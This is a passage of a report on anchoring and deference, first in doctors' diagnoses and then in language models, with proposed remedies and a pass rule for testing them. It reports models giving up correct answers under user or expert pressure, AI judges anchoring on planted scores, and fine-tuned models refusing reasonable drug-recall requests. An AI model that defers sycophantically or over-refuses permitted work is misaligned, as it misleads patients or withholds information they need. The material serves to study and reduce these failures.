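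The doctors with checklists considered about twice as many diagnoses (6.5 against 3.4). Their average error rate was 11.2 per cent, compared with 17.8 for the others, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance with so few doctors. The researchers estimated that an adequate trial would have needed 230 patients in each group. Reading the checklist led a doctor to correct a wrong diagnosis only once, when a patient's swollen legs turned out to be a side effect of medication. If the lower error rate is real, most of the reduction must have come from something else, such as more careful thinking by doctors who knew they would soon have to read out a list.

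### Warning doctors about bias

Cognitive forcing strategies are rules that a doctor learns to apply when she recognises a situation where bias is likely. One such rule is to always look for another fracture after finding one on an X-ray. In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues tested this kind of training on Canadian medical students during a four-week emergency medicine rotation.

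The 145 students in the training group attended a 90-minute seminar on availability bias and the habit of ending a search after finding one diagnosis, a form of premature closure. They practised on cases, received feedback and discussed where else the biases might occur. Another 46 students had that time for private study. More than three weeks later, both groups took a computer-based exam that included six relevant cases.

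| | Training | No training |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Named a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Found an uncommon diagnosis that resembles a common one | 45% | 45% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Students in both groups named a second diagnosis at least as often when there was none to find as when there was one. Many of them must therefore have been guessing.

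The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 20 percentage points, so it can't rule out a small benefit. The researchers also assigned whole rotations to each group by date instead of randomising students. They suggest novices may have little to gain from such training, because it aims to correct quick intuitive judgements and novices mostly reason step by step. If so, experienced doctors might benefit more.

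O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested SLOW, a reminder that doctors used during each case. Its letters stood for four prompts: whether the doctor is sure and why, what is lacking in the data, what if the opposite were true, and what the worst case would be. The "opposite" prompt was specifically meant to counter anchoring. Volunteers solved ten online cases, each designed to trigger a bias, and half of the volunteers had to complete the SLOW checklist after every case.

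The SLOW group got 2.8 cases right on average and the control group 3.1. The trial lost about three-quarters of its 300 recruits, mostly because they gave up after a question or two, and its final sample was less than half the planned size. Even so, the 95 per cent interval, which runs from 0.94 fewer correct answers to 0.45 more, excludes the one extra correct answer in ten that the researchers had hoped for. The reminder did not slow people down significantly, so some may have just clicked through it.

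Two of the ten cases involved diagnosis momentum, so they come closest to testing resistance to someone else's opinion. In one, 4 of 37 people with SLOW and 3 of 37 without it gave the right answer. In the other, which also involved misleading framing, 11 people with SLOW and 15 without it gave the right answer.

In separate interviews, 20 doctors and students talked through the cases, most of them using SLOW. They liked the tool, and O'Sullivan and Schofield thought it led to safer plans even when the diagnosis stayed wrong. A plan to watch for danger signs can protect a misdiagnosed patient, and the trial's score didn't measure this benefit. But participants' approval of the tool is poor evidence that it improves diagnosis, as the trial's results show.

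Bias training has worked in at least one trial. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals learned about cognitive errors and how to counter them, then made fewer mistakes on written cases of possible bipolar disorder in children. Each case was designed to provoke a particular error, and all concerned the same disorder, so the training matched the test much more closely than a general seminar would match the work of an emergency department.

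### Pooled results

A systematic search in 2016 found 28 studies of ways to improve diagnostic reasoning. Guided reflection was the most consistently successful method, supported by five studies. The null result from Lambe's study of 186 students came two years later.

*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) combined 29 controlled experiments with 2,732 participants. It covered tools that a doctor could use while working, such as checklists and reflection, and left out purely educational ones. The reviewers expressed the effect as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

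*g* = (average score with the tool − average score without it) / standard deviation of the scores.

Without the three studies that let participants train with the tool first, *g* was 0.20 (95 per cent interval 0.10 to 0.29). If doctors' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that is a gain of 4 points. The average doctor with a tool would do better than about 58 per cent of doctors without one.

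The reviewers found no significant differences between subgroups, so the pooled data do not confirm that one type of tool works better than another. The case for lists of diagnoses over lists of thinking steps rests on a few small comparisons, and this result weakens it. But 26 varied experiments may be too few to detect such a difference.

A more recent review is far more positive, but it answers a broader question. *How and When Should Clinical Reasoning Be Taught in Undergraduate Medicine*, from December 2025, found 50 studies of teaching published between 2014 and 2024, of which 46 reported a measurable improvement. The improvements included better information gathering, higher performance scores and more accurate diagnoses. A 92 per cent success rate across such different measures also suggests that some failures may have gone unpublished. The review supports teaching clinical reasoning,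 but it gives little reason to think that a particular lesson would stop a doctor from anchoring on a colleague's words.

### Missing knowledge or biased thinking

Researchers disagree about why the warnings failed. Pat Croskerry, who has catalogued 32 biases that can affect diagnosis, thinks doctors can learn to notice and override their biases, and that this training should start early. Geoffrey Norman, a co-author of the Canadian seminar trial, is among those who think many errors come from gaps in medical knowledge. A doctor who doesn't know how a clot differs from a chest infection cannot correct her mistake, even if she understands anchoring well.

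If bias is the main cause of errors, doctors should make fewer errors when they slow down and learn to recognise biases, whatever their medical knowledge. If missing knowledge is the main cause, they should make fewer errors with experience and specific teaching, and slowing down should matter little.

The knowledge account explains why the seminar and the SLOW prompts failed, since neither taught anything about a disease. It also explains why lists of diagnoses helped but just telling people to think of alternatives did not, and why reflection did not help Lambe's students. Its strongest support is the Brazilian trial, in which studying the diseases improved diagnosis a week later without any mention of bias.

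But some results are hard to explain by missing knowledge alone. In the Rotterdam trial, residents' scores rose after reflection even though it added no medical facts, so they must have known things they hadn't used the first time. Many of the students who heard the family doctor's wrong diagnosis knew which features point to a heart attack but did not ask about them. In another of Mamede's experiments, participants became more accurate just from being told that the faculty had found the cases difficult. Experience doesn't reliably protect doctors from bias either. The second-year residents in Rotterdam were more prone to it than the first-years, and Sherbino and colleagues note that the few studies of experts suggest they may be more susceptible than novices.

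O'Sullivan and Schofield add that their cases required no advanced knowledge, so ignorance could not explain the high error rate. This is a fair point against the knowledge account, but it doesn't support bias training, because their prompts failed on the same cases.

Most of these results fit a combination of the two accounts. A suggestion can stop a doctor from using knowledge she has, and a remedy works if it brings that knowledge back to mind. Reflection does this by making her search for contrary findings, and a checklist does it by naming a rival diagnosis. A doctor who gets only a general warning learns that she may be wrong but not where to look. Mamede and colleagues also allow for such a combination, saying that their findings do not rule out an influence of bias on reasoning.

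Researchers could test this more directly by quoting the same wrong diagnosis from a colleague to every doctor. One group would then get a warning about anchoring, another a list of findings that distinguish the suggested disease from the alternatives, and a third nothing. The researchers would also have to measure each doctor's knowledge beforehand. If the warning helped only the doctors who already knew the distinguishing findings, both sides would be partly right.

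The table sets out the strongest result for each remedy.

| Remedy | Strongest evidence | Size of effect | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate reflection | *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, 36 residents | 7 to 12 points higher on look-alike cases; no gain in a later trial with students | Written cases |
| Studying what separates similar diseases | Mamede and colleagues, 91 residents | 16 points higher after a misleading case, 5 points otherwise | Written cases |
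| List of diagnoses before the first question | Kostopoulou and colleagues, 297 GPs | 6 points higher | Simulated patients |
| Checklist of diagnoses | Kämmer and colleagues, 90 students | 26 points higher if the list has the right answer, 6 points lower (possibly chance) if not | Simulated patients |
| Checklist of diagnoses, read aloud | Iowa trial, 14 doctors and 100 patients | 6.6 points fewer errors, possibly chance | Real patients |
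| Prompts to question one's thinking | O’Sullivan and Schofield, 74 people in the comparison | 0.3 fewer correct cases out of ten, possibly chance | Written cases |
| Seminar on bias | Sherbino and colleagues, 191 students | No significant difference | Written cases with X-rays or heart tracings |
| Reasoning tools of all kinds | *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, 26 experiments after exclusions | *g* = 0.20, a small gain | Controlled experiments |

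## Reducing deference in models without making them ignore people

Developers can reduce deference by changing what a model reads, what its prompt tells it to do, how they train it, or what advice the product lets it give. The first two changes need only a few extra lines of text or an extra run of the model. Training needs data and computing power, and clinicians have to write and update the rules about what advice the product can give.

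Any of these remedies can go too far. Shapira and colleagues gave several models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, instructions not to defer to users. The instructions mentioned only users, but the models also became less likely to accept answers from experts, textbooks and lookup tools. The more an instruction reduced agreement with the user, the more it reduced the use of these other sources (a correlation of 0.87).

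### Answering before reading the opinion

Since a model needn't remember an earlier reading of a message, a developer can have it answer from the findings alone, and only then show it the opinion and ask what new evidence the opinion adds. For the breathless user, this two-pass procedure would work as follows:

1. The model sorts her message into findings (a week of worsening breathlessness, and a stop halfway up the stairs today), opinions (her partner thinks it is stress) and wishes (she would rather not spend tonight in a waiting room).
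2. In a fresh conversation, the model sees only the findings. It lists the possible causes, says how urgently she needs care, and names any further facts that would change its advice. The program stores this answer.
3. The model then sees the stored answer and the partner's opinion. The prompt asks what the opinion adds to the findings, and doesn't ask for a new diagnosis.
4. If the opinion adds a finding, the program puts it on the list and repeats step 2. If it adds nothing, the stored advice stands. If the model can't tell, the advice also stands, and the reply includes a question for the user.
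5. The model writes the reply with the whole message in view, but has to keep the stored level of urgency.

The reply might read: "Please see a doctor today. Stress can cause breathlessness, but yours has been getting worse for a week, so a doctor should examine you before you put it down to stress. Did your partner notice anything that made him think of stress? If you have chest pain, faint or struggle to speak, call an ambulance."

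Her answer to that question decides what happens next.

| What the opinion rests on | Effect on the advice |
|---|---|
| The partner knows only what she told the model | None |
| He saw that she couldn't finish a sentence on the stairs | A new finding, which may raise the urgency |
| He has watched her have three panic attacks just like this | A new finding, which makes stress more likely |
| A doctor examined her this afternoon and found normal oxygen and a clear chest | New findings, which may lower the urgency |

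Step 3 should also include checking whether the speaker has relevant expertise. For example, if a cardiologist comments on a heart tracing, the model should look at the tracing again with her point in mind, even if she adds no new facts.

Step 2 has a precedent. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) had Llama 2 rewrite each prompt without the user's opinion and then answer from the rewritten version. On 200 trivia prompts that contained opinions, accuracy rose from 62.8 to 80.3 per cent, compared with 82.0 per cent when the researchers left the opinions out themselves. But two of the three kinds of opinion in this test pointed away from the right answer, which favours any method that discards opinions. When the user suggested the right answer, Llama 2 lost the benefit of the suggestion. Step 3 is meant to prevent that loss.

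Leaving the opinion in the prompt and telling the model to look past it seems to work less well. In *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025) had models summarise the objective findings in a medical image and then answer, all in one reply. On questions where social pressure had turned a correct answer wrong, this restored the correct answer 40.6 per cent of the time on average across 16 models, compared with 24.5 per cent for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. When the pressure was a correction from an expert, it worked only 20.3 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models' summaries sometimes left out features of the image that contradicted the expert. The sorting in step 1 could go wrong in the same way, so the model should copy findings word for word, which a program can check.

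AI judges, which are models that grade other models' work, have a similar problem. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) told eight judges that a piece of work was a revision and gave them a low score from a supposed earlier round (*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*). The score was random, but seven judges lowered their own grades, by as much as 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 5. In the main test of remedies, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the earlier score reduced the effect. An agent should therefore form its own view before it sees another agent's verdict, such as "low risk, checks passed."

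Answering first is not enough to protect an answer. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026), four small open models answered questions, and the user then suggested a wrong answer. The models gave up between 17 and 74 per cent of their correct answers on average. Step 3 therefore asks a narrow question instead of inviting the model to reconsider, and the program stores the urgency level. None of these studies tested step 3, so the full procedure still needs a trial.

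The procedure's closest parallels in medicine are deliberate reflection and the list of diagnoses that GPs saw only after giving their own. But those doctors could not forget what they had already read, so the similarity is only plausible.

### Warnings, worked examples and questions

*Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* (Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues, 2024) introduced BiasMedQA, the main early test of prompts meant to reduce bias. BiasMedQA takes 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and adds to each a sentence that points to a wrong answer. Some of these sentences cite other people, such as a patient convinced of a diagnosis or colleagues who supposedly agree on one. Others mention a recent similar patient or the hospital's usual practice. The added sentences lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on average, and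 by 14.0 when they were about colleagues.

Schmidgall and colleagues tried three remedies. A short warning about the bias raised average accuracy by 3.5 to 6.5 points in five of the six models. GPT-3.5 gained 6.1 points from the warning, 4.3 from one example of a wrong answer caused by the bias, and 5.2 from that example plus a second one with a correct answer. GPT-4 did best with both examples, gaining about 8 points. Llama 2 lost 4.1 points with the two examples, and PaLM 2 refused to answer almost every prompt that contained them.

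With both examples, GPT-4 scored 75.2 per cent, higher than its 72.7 per cent with no misleading sentence, possibly because every added opinion was wrong. A model that learned never to pick the suggested option would have one fewer wrong option to choose from. The examples may also have helped with exam questions in general. Either way, BiasMedQA scores can't show whether a model has become better at weighing opinions or just rejects them all.

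The warnings given to models resemble the seminar on bias and the SLOW checklist, neither of which measurably helped doctors and students. The warnings may have worked better because each one matched the bias in the question, whereas the students had to recognise a bias for themselves, weeks after the seminar. A chatbot in ordinary use is in much the same position as the students, since its developer doesn't know which messages will contain a misleading opinion. The comparison is plausible, but these studies didn't give doctors and models the same warnings on the same cases.

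General instructions are less dependable. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that telling models not to be sycophantic helped some, had little effect on others and made some worse. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, an instruction to check the user's claims before agreeing cut a small Llama model's flip rate from 57.4 to 21.8 per cent, but a small Qwen model's only from 51.3 to 48.3. The instruction also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, from 57.0 to 35.9 per cent, a loss that the flip rate doesn't show.

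Longer reasoning doesn't reliably reduce deference either. Lopez and colleagues found that it reduced the influence of a misleading clinician on some models, but in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) the reasoning version of a model was never less biased than the non-reasoning version. Asking models to restate the anchor before answering reduced anchoring on all five items tested, but the effect was small and could be due to chance.

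Dubois and colleagues had more success when they told models to turn any statement from the user into a question, repeat the question and then answer it. For example, "I believe early risers are healthier" would become "Are early risers healthier?" This lowered sycophancy by 0.97 on the scale of their statistical model, compared with 0.62 for an instruction not to be sycophantic. When one model wrote the question and another answered it, the reduction was 1.68. This version may have worked best because the second model never saw the user's statement.

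The experiment used questions with no single right answer, so it doesn't show whether the rewriting made answers more accurate. It also covered only the user's own claims. In the breathlessness message, the same instruction would turn "My partner thinks it's only stress" into "Is it only stress?" Removing the partner does no harm if he knows nothing new. But "My doctor examined me today and thinks it's only stress" could become the same question, which would omit the examination. A better version is "How likely is stress, given that a doctor examined her today?"

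This remedy resembles a medical referral that describes the problem without suggesting a diagnosis. Meyer's students recognised the heart attack far more often when the family doctor had named no diagnosis than when he had named the wrong one. The comparison is plausible, but Meyer and colleagues were testing the harm a suggestion does, not a remedy for it.

### Training on both right and wrong opinions

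*Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* was an early attempt to solve the problem through training. In this 2023 paper, Jerry Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further) on a small set of artificial examples. According to Ma and colleagues, the examples teach a model to keep its original answer when the user disagrees.

Models taught that lesson can easily become stubborn. Ma and colleagues trained models on examples of keeping a right answer under pressure, examples of correcting a wrong answer after reading a reference note, or both. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1 on a set of fact-checking questions, in percentage points.

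| Training examples | Right answers given up under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after a note |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 |
| Using evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 |

The trade-off doesn't always occur. On questions about less well-known people and things, training the same model to resist pressure reduced the answers it gave up by 41.9 points and raised corrections by 9.6. Training on both kinds of example improved both behaviours on three of the four question sets for Llama-3.1, but on only one for Qwen3, which had resisted pressure best before any training. Ma and colleagues saw the same trade-off with a method closer to Wei's.

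In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained models to reject illogical medical requests. A typical request was for a letter telling people to avoid a brand-name drug because of new side effects and take the generic version instead, although the two are the same drug. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote all 50 letters. When the prompt allowed them to refuse and reminded them to recall what the drugs were, they refused 94 per cent of the requests and explained why.

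Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned two smaller models on 300 such requests, each paired with a refusal. They tested the models on 100 similar requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data. GPT-4o mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100, and Llama 3's from 30 to 99. Llama 3 gave the correct reason in only 70 of its refusals, which suggests that it had partly learned to refuse this type of request without identifying what was wrong with it.

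The fine-tuned models also refused some reasonable requests. Out of 20, half of them based on real drug recalls, GPT-4o mini fulfilled 15 and Llama 3 fulfilled 12. Chen and colleagues regard this as an acceptable balance because the models explained their refusals. However, an explanation does little for a patient who needs to know about a recall. Some over-refusal is to be expected, since every request in the training data deserved a refusal.

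Training data on quoted opinions would need to include right and wrong ones from every kind of source: users, relatives, experts, documents and AI agents. If the doctors in the data were always right and the partners always wrong, a model could learn to judge opinions by the source's role. If most opinions were wrong, it could learn to reject them all. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a study of models that process audio, used 3,750 examples of resisting misleading feedback and 1,250 aimed at the opposite behaviour. An even split would be a safer starting point for quoted opinions.

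The data should also vary whether the speaker knows anything new. With five kinds of speaker, right and wrong opinions, and opinions with and without new evidence, each case would have 20 versions. The target answer in each should be the one the evidence supports. If the partner guesses correctly but knows nothing new, the model should give the same advice as when he guesses wrong. Rewarding the model for agreeing with him whenever he was right would train it to defer.

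This kind of data plausibly resembles the exercise in which Brazilian residents studied what separates similar diseases, since in both cases the learner has to find the evidence that decides between two answers. However, the residents' training on jaundice didn't help them with diarrhoea, whereas Chen's models also refused illogical requests about singers, writers and places more often. The tasks differed too, because the residents were learning medical facts, while the models already had the drug knowledge and were learning when to refuse.

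Developers can also edit a trained model directly, for example by removing the authority direction described earlier. Shapira and colleagues instead set 1,000 of a model's billions of weights to zero, choosing weights that supported agreement with mistaken users. In Llama-3.1, the flip rate fell from 57.4 to 37.5 per cent. Measured in log-odds, a reliable source's wrong answers influenced the model 40 per cent less after the edit, but its correct answers influenced it 53 per cent less. The edit was more selective in Qwen2.5, where the reductions were 36 per cent for wrong answers and 25 per cent for correct ones.

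### A minimum level of urgency

Developers can also limit the damage with a rule enforced outside the model. A minimum-urgency rule sets the least urgent advice a chatbot may give when a message contains certain findings, regardless of any reassurance the message quotes. For instance, clinicians might decide that anyone whose breathlessness is getting worse and interferes with climbing stairs should see a doctor the same day. A program would then check each reply and send back any that advised less urgent care.

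A version that takes less work uses the model's own answer to the findings alone as the minimum. This would have stopped the relative's remark from lowering Claude Opus 4.6's advice in the ketoacidosis case. In ChatGPT Health's asthma case, nearly all the answers were wrong even without a remark, so only a minimum written by clinicians would have helped.

The program shouldn't ask the model to rate the urgency twice and keep the higher answer. Suppose random variation leads a model to recommend urgent care 20 per cent of the time for a patient who doesn't need it. If it answers twice independently and the program keeps the more urgent answer, that figure rises to 36 per cent. The model should reassess the urgency only when there is a new finding.

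The rule must also let new findings lower the minimum. Otherwise it would cause the same unnecessary visits as ignoring the examining doctors in the earlier worked example. It could ignore "my doctor said it was nothing" but accept a normal oxygen reading, or an examination that took place after the latest symptom began.

Hospitals use fixed triggers of this sort, such as the escalation procedures in the Melbourne programme. Those procedures raise the level of care in response to alarm, whereas a minimum-urgency rule stops reassurance from lowering it. The comparison is plausible, but only a trial could show whether such a rule would keep a chatbot from missing emergencies without sending too many people to hospital.

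### Dismissing a doctor or parent who is right

A model that has learned to distrust quoted opinions can give them too little weight. It might tell a patient to go to hospital hours after a doctor has examined her and found nothing wrong. It might also tell a frightened parent that a child can wait until Monday, because the symptoms in the message sound mild and the model has discounted the parent's fear.

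The second mistake can do a lot of harm even when most alarms are false. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 patients have an emergency, and that relatives raise the alarm for 4 of them and for 39 of the other 980. Ignoring all 43 alarms avoids 39 unnecessary visits but misses 4 emergencies. If a missed emergency is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, missing those 4 is as bad as making 76 unnecessary visits, which is more than the 39 avoided.

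The two-pass procedure could cause this mistake too. "She isn't herself and I'm scared" contains no measurement, so the model might classify it as an opinion and leave it out of step 2. It would be safer to treat alarm from someone who knows the patient well as a finding, and to ask what has changed. A parent may have noticed that a child is harder to wake but not thought to mention it.

### A pass rule

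A low flip rate is therefore not enough to show that a remedy works. Let *A* be the share of questions the model gets right without an opinion, and *p* the share of the time that a speaker is right. Let *f* be the flip rate and *u* the correct uptake, each after subtracting the rate on a plain rerun. If the speaker's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, hearing the speaker changes the model's accuracy by

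(1 − *A*) × *p* × *u* − *A* × (1 − *p*) × *f*.

The first term is the gain from correct opinions, and the second is the loss from wrong ones. The table applies the formula to an invented model that gets 80 per cent of questions right by itself and, for simplicity, responds to both speakers in the same way.

| Version of the model | *f* | *u* | Change with a speaker who is right half the time | Change with a speaker who is right 90% of the time |
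|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any remedy | 25% | 40% | −6.0 points | +5.2 points |
| Ignores all opinions | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Weighs opinions better | 5% | 36% | +1.6 points | +6.1 points |

A remedy should pass only if it meets all of these conditions:

- When a speaker knows nothing new, wrong opinions raise the flip rate by no more than 5 percentage points above a plain rerun, in cases well away from the threshold for urgent care.
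- When a speaker has new evidence or relevant skill, correct uptake falls by no more than 5 points from its level before the remedy, and the overall change in accuracy is at least as good as before.
- Accuracy with no opinion in the prompt does not fall.

The 5-point limits are a judgement, and clinicians may want stricter ones for emergencies. The first condition applies only to speakers who know nothing new, because a model should sometimes follow a reliable doctor who turns out to be wrong. Each kind of speaker has to pass separately, since a model that ignores doctors and follows partners could still have an acceptable average. The test should include the user, because removing the source direction made GPT-OSS agree with users slightly more. It should also include both reassurance and alarm.

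Measuring correct uptake in a capable model takes many questions, because it can only be measured on those the model gets wrong. A model that gets 95 per cent of 200 questions right leaves only 10, so each one changes the measured rate by 10 percentage points. Estimating uptake to within about 10 points takes roughly 100 wrong answers, or 2,000 questions at that accuracy. Reliably detecting a 5-point drop would take more.

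Testers can learn more from each case by leaving out a finding that would settle it, such as a low oxygen reading, and including the conclusion of a doctor who took the reading. The model will then often be wrong without her conclusion, because she has evidence it lacks. A second version, in which the doctor has only read the same message as the model, would show whether the model is responding to her evidence or to her title.
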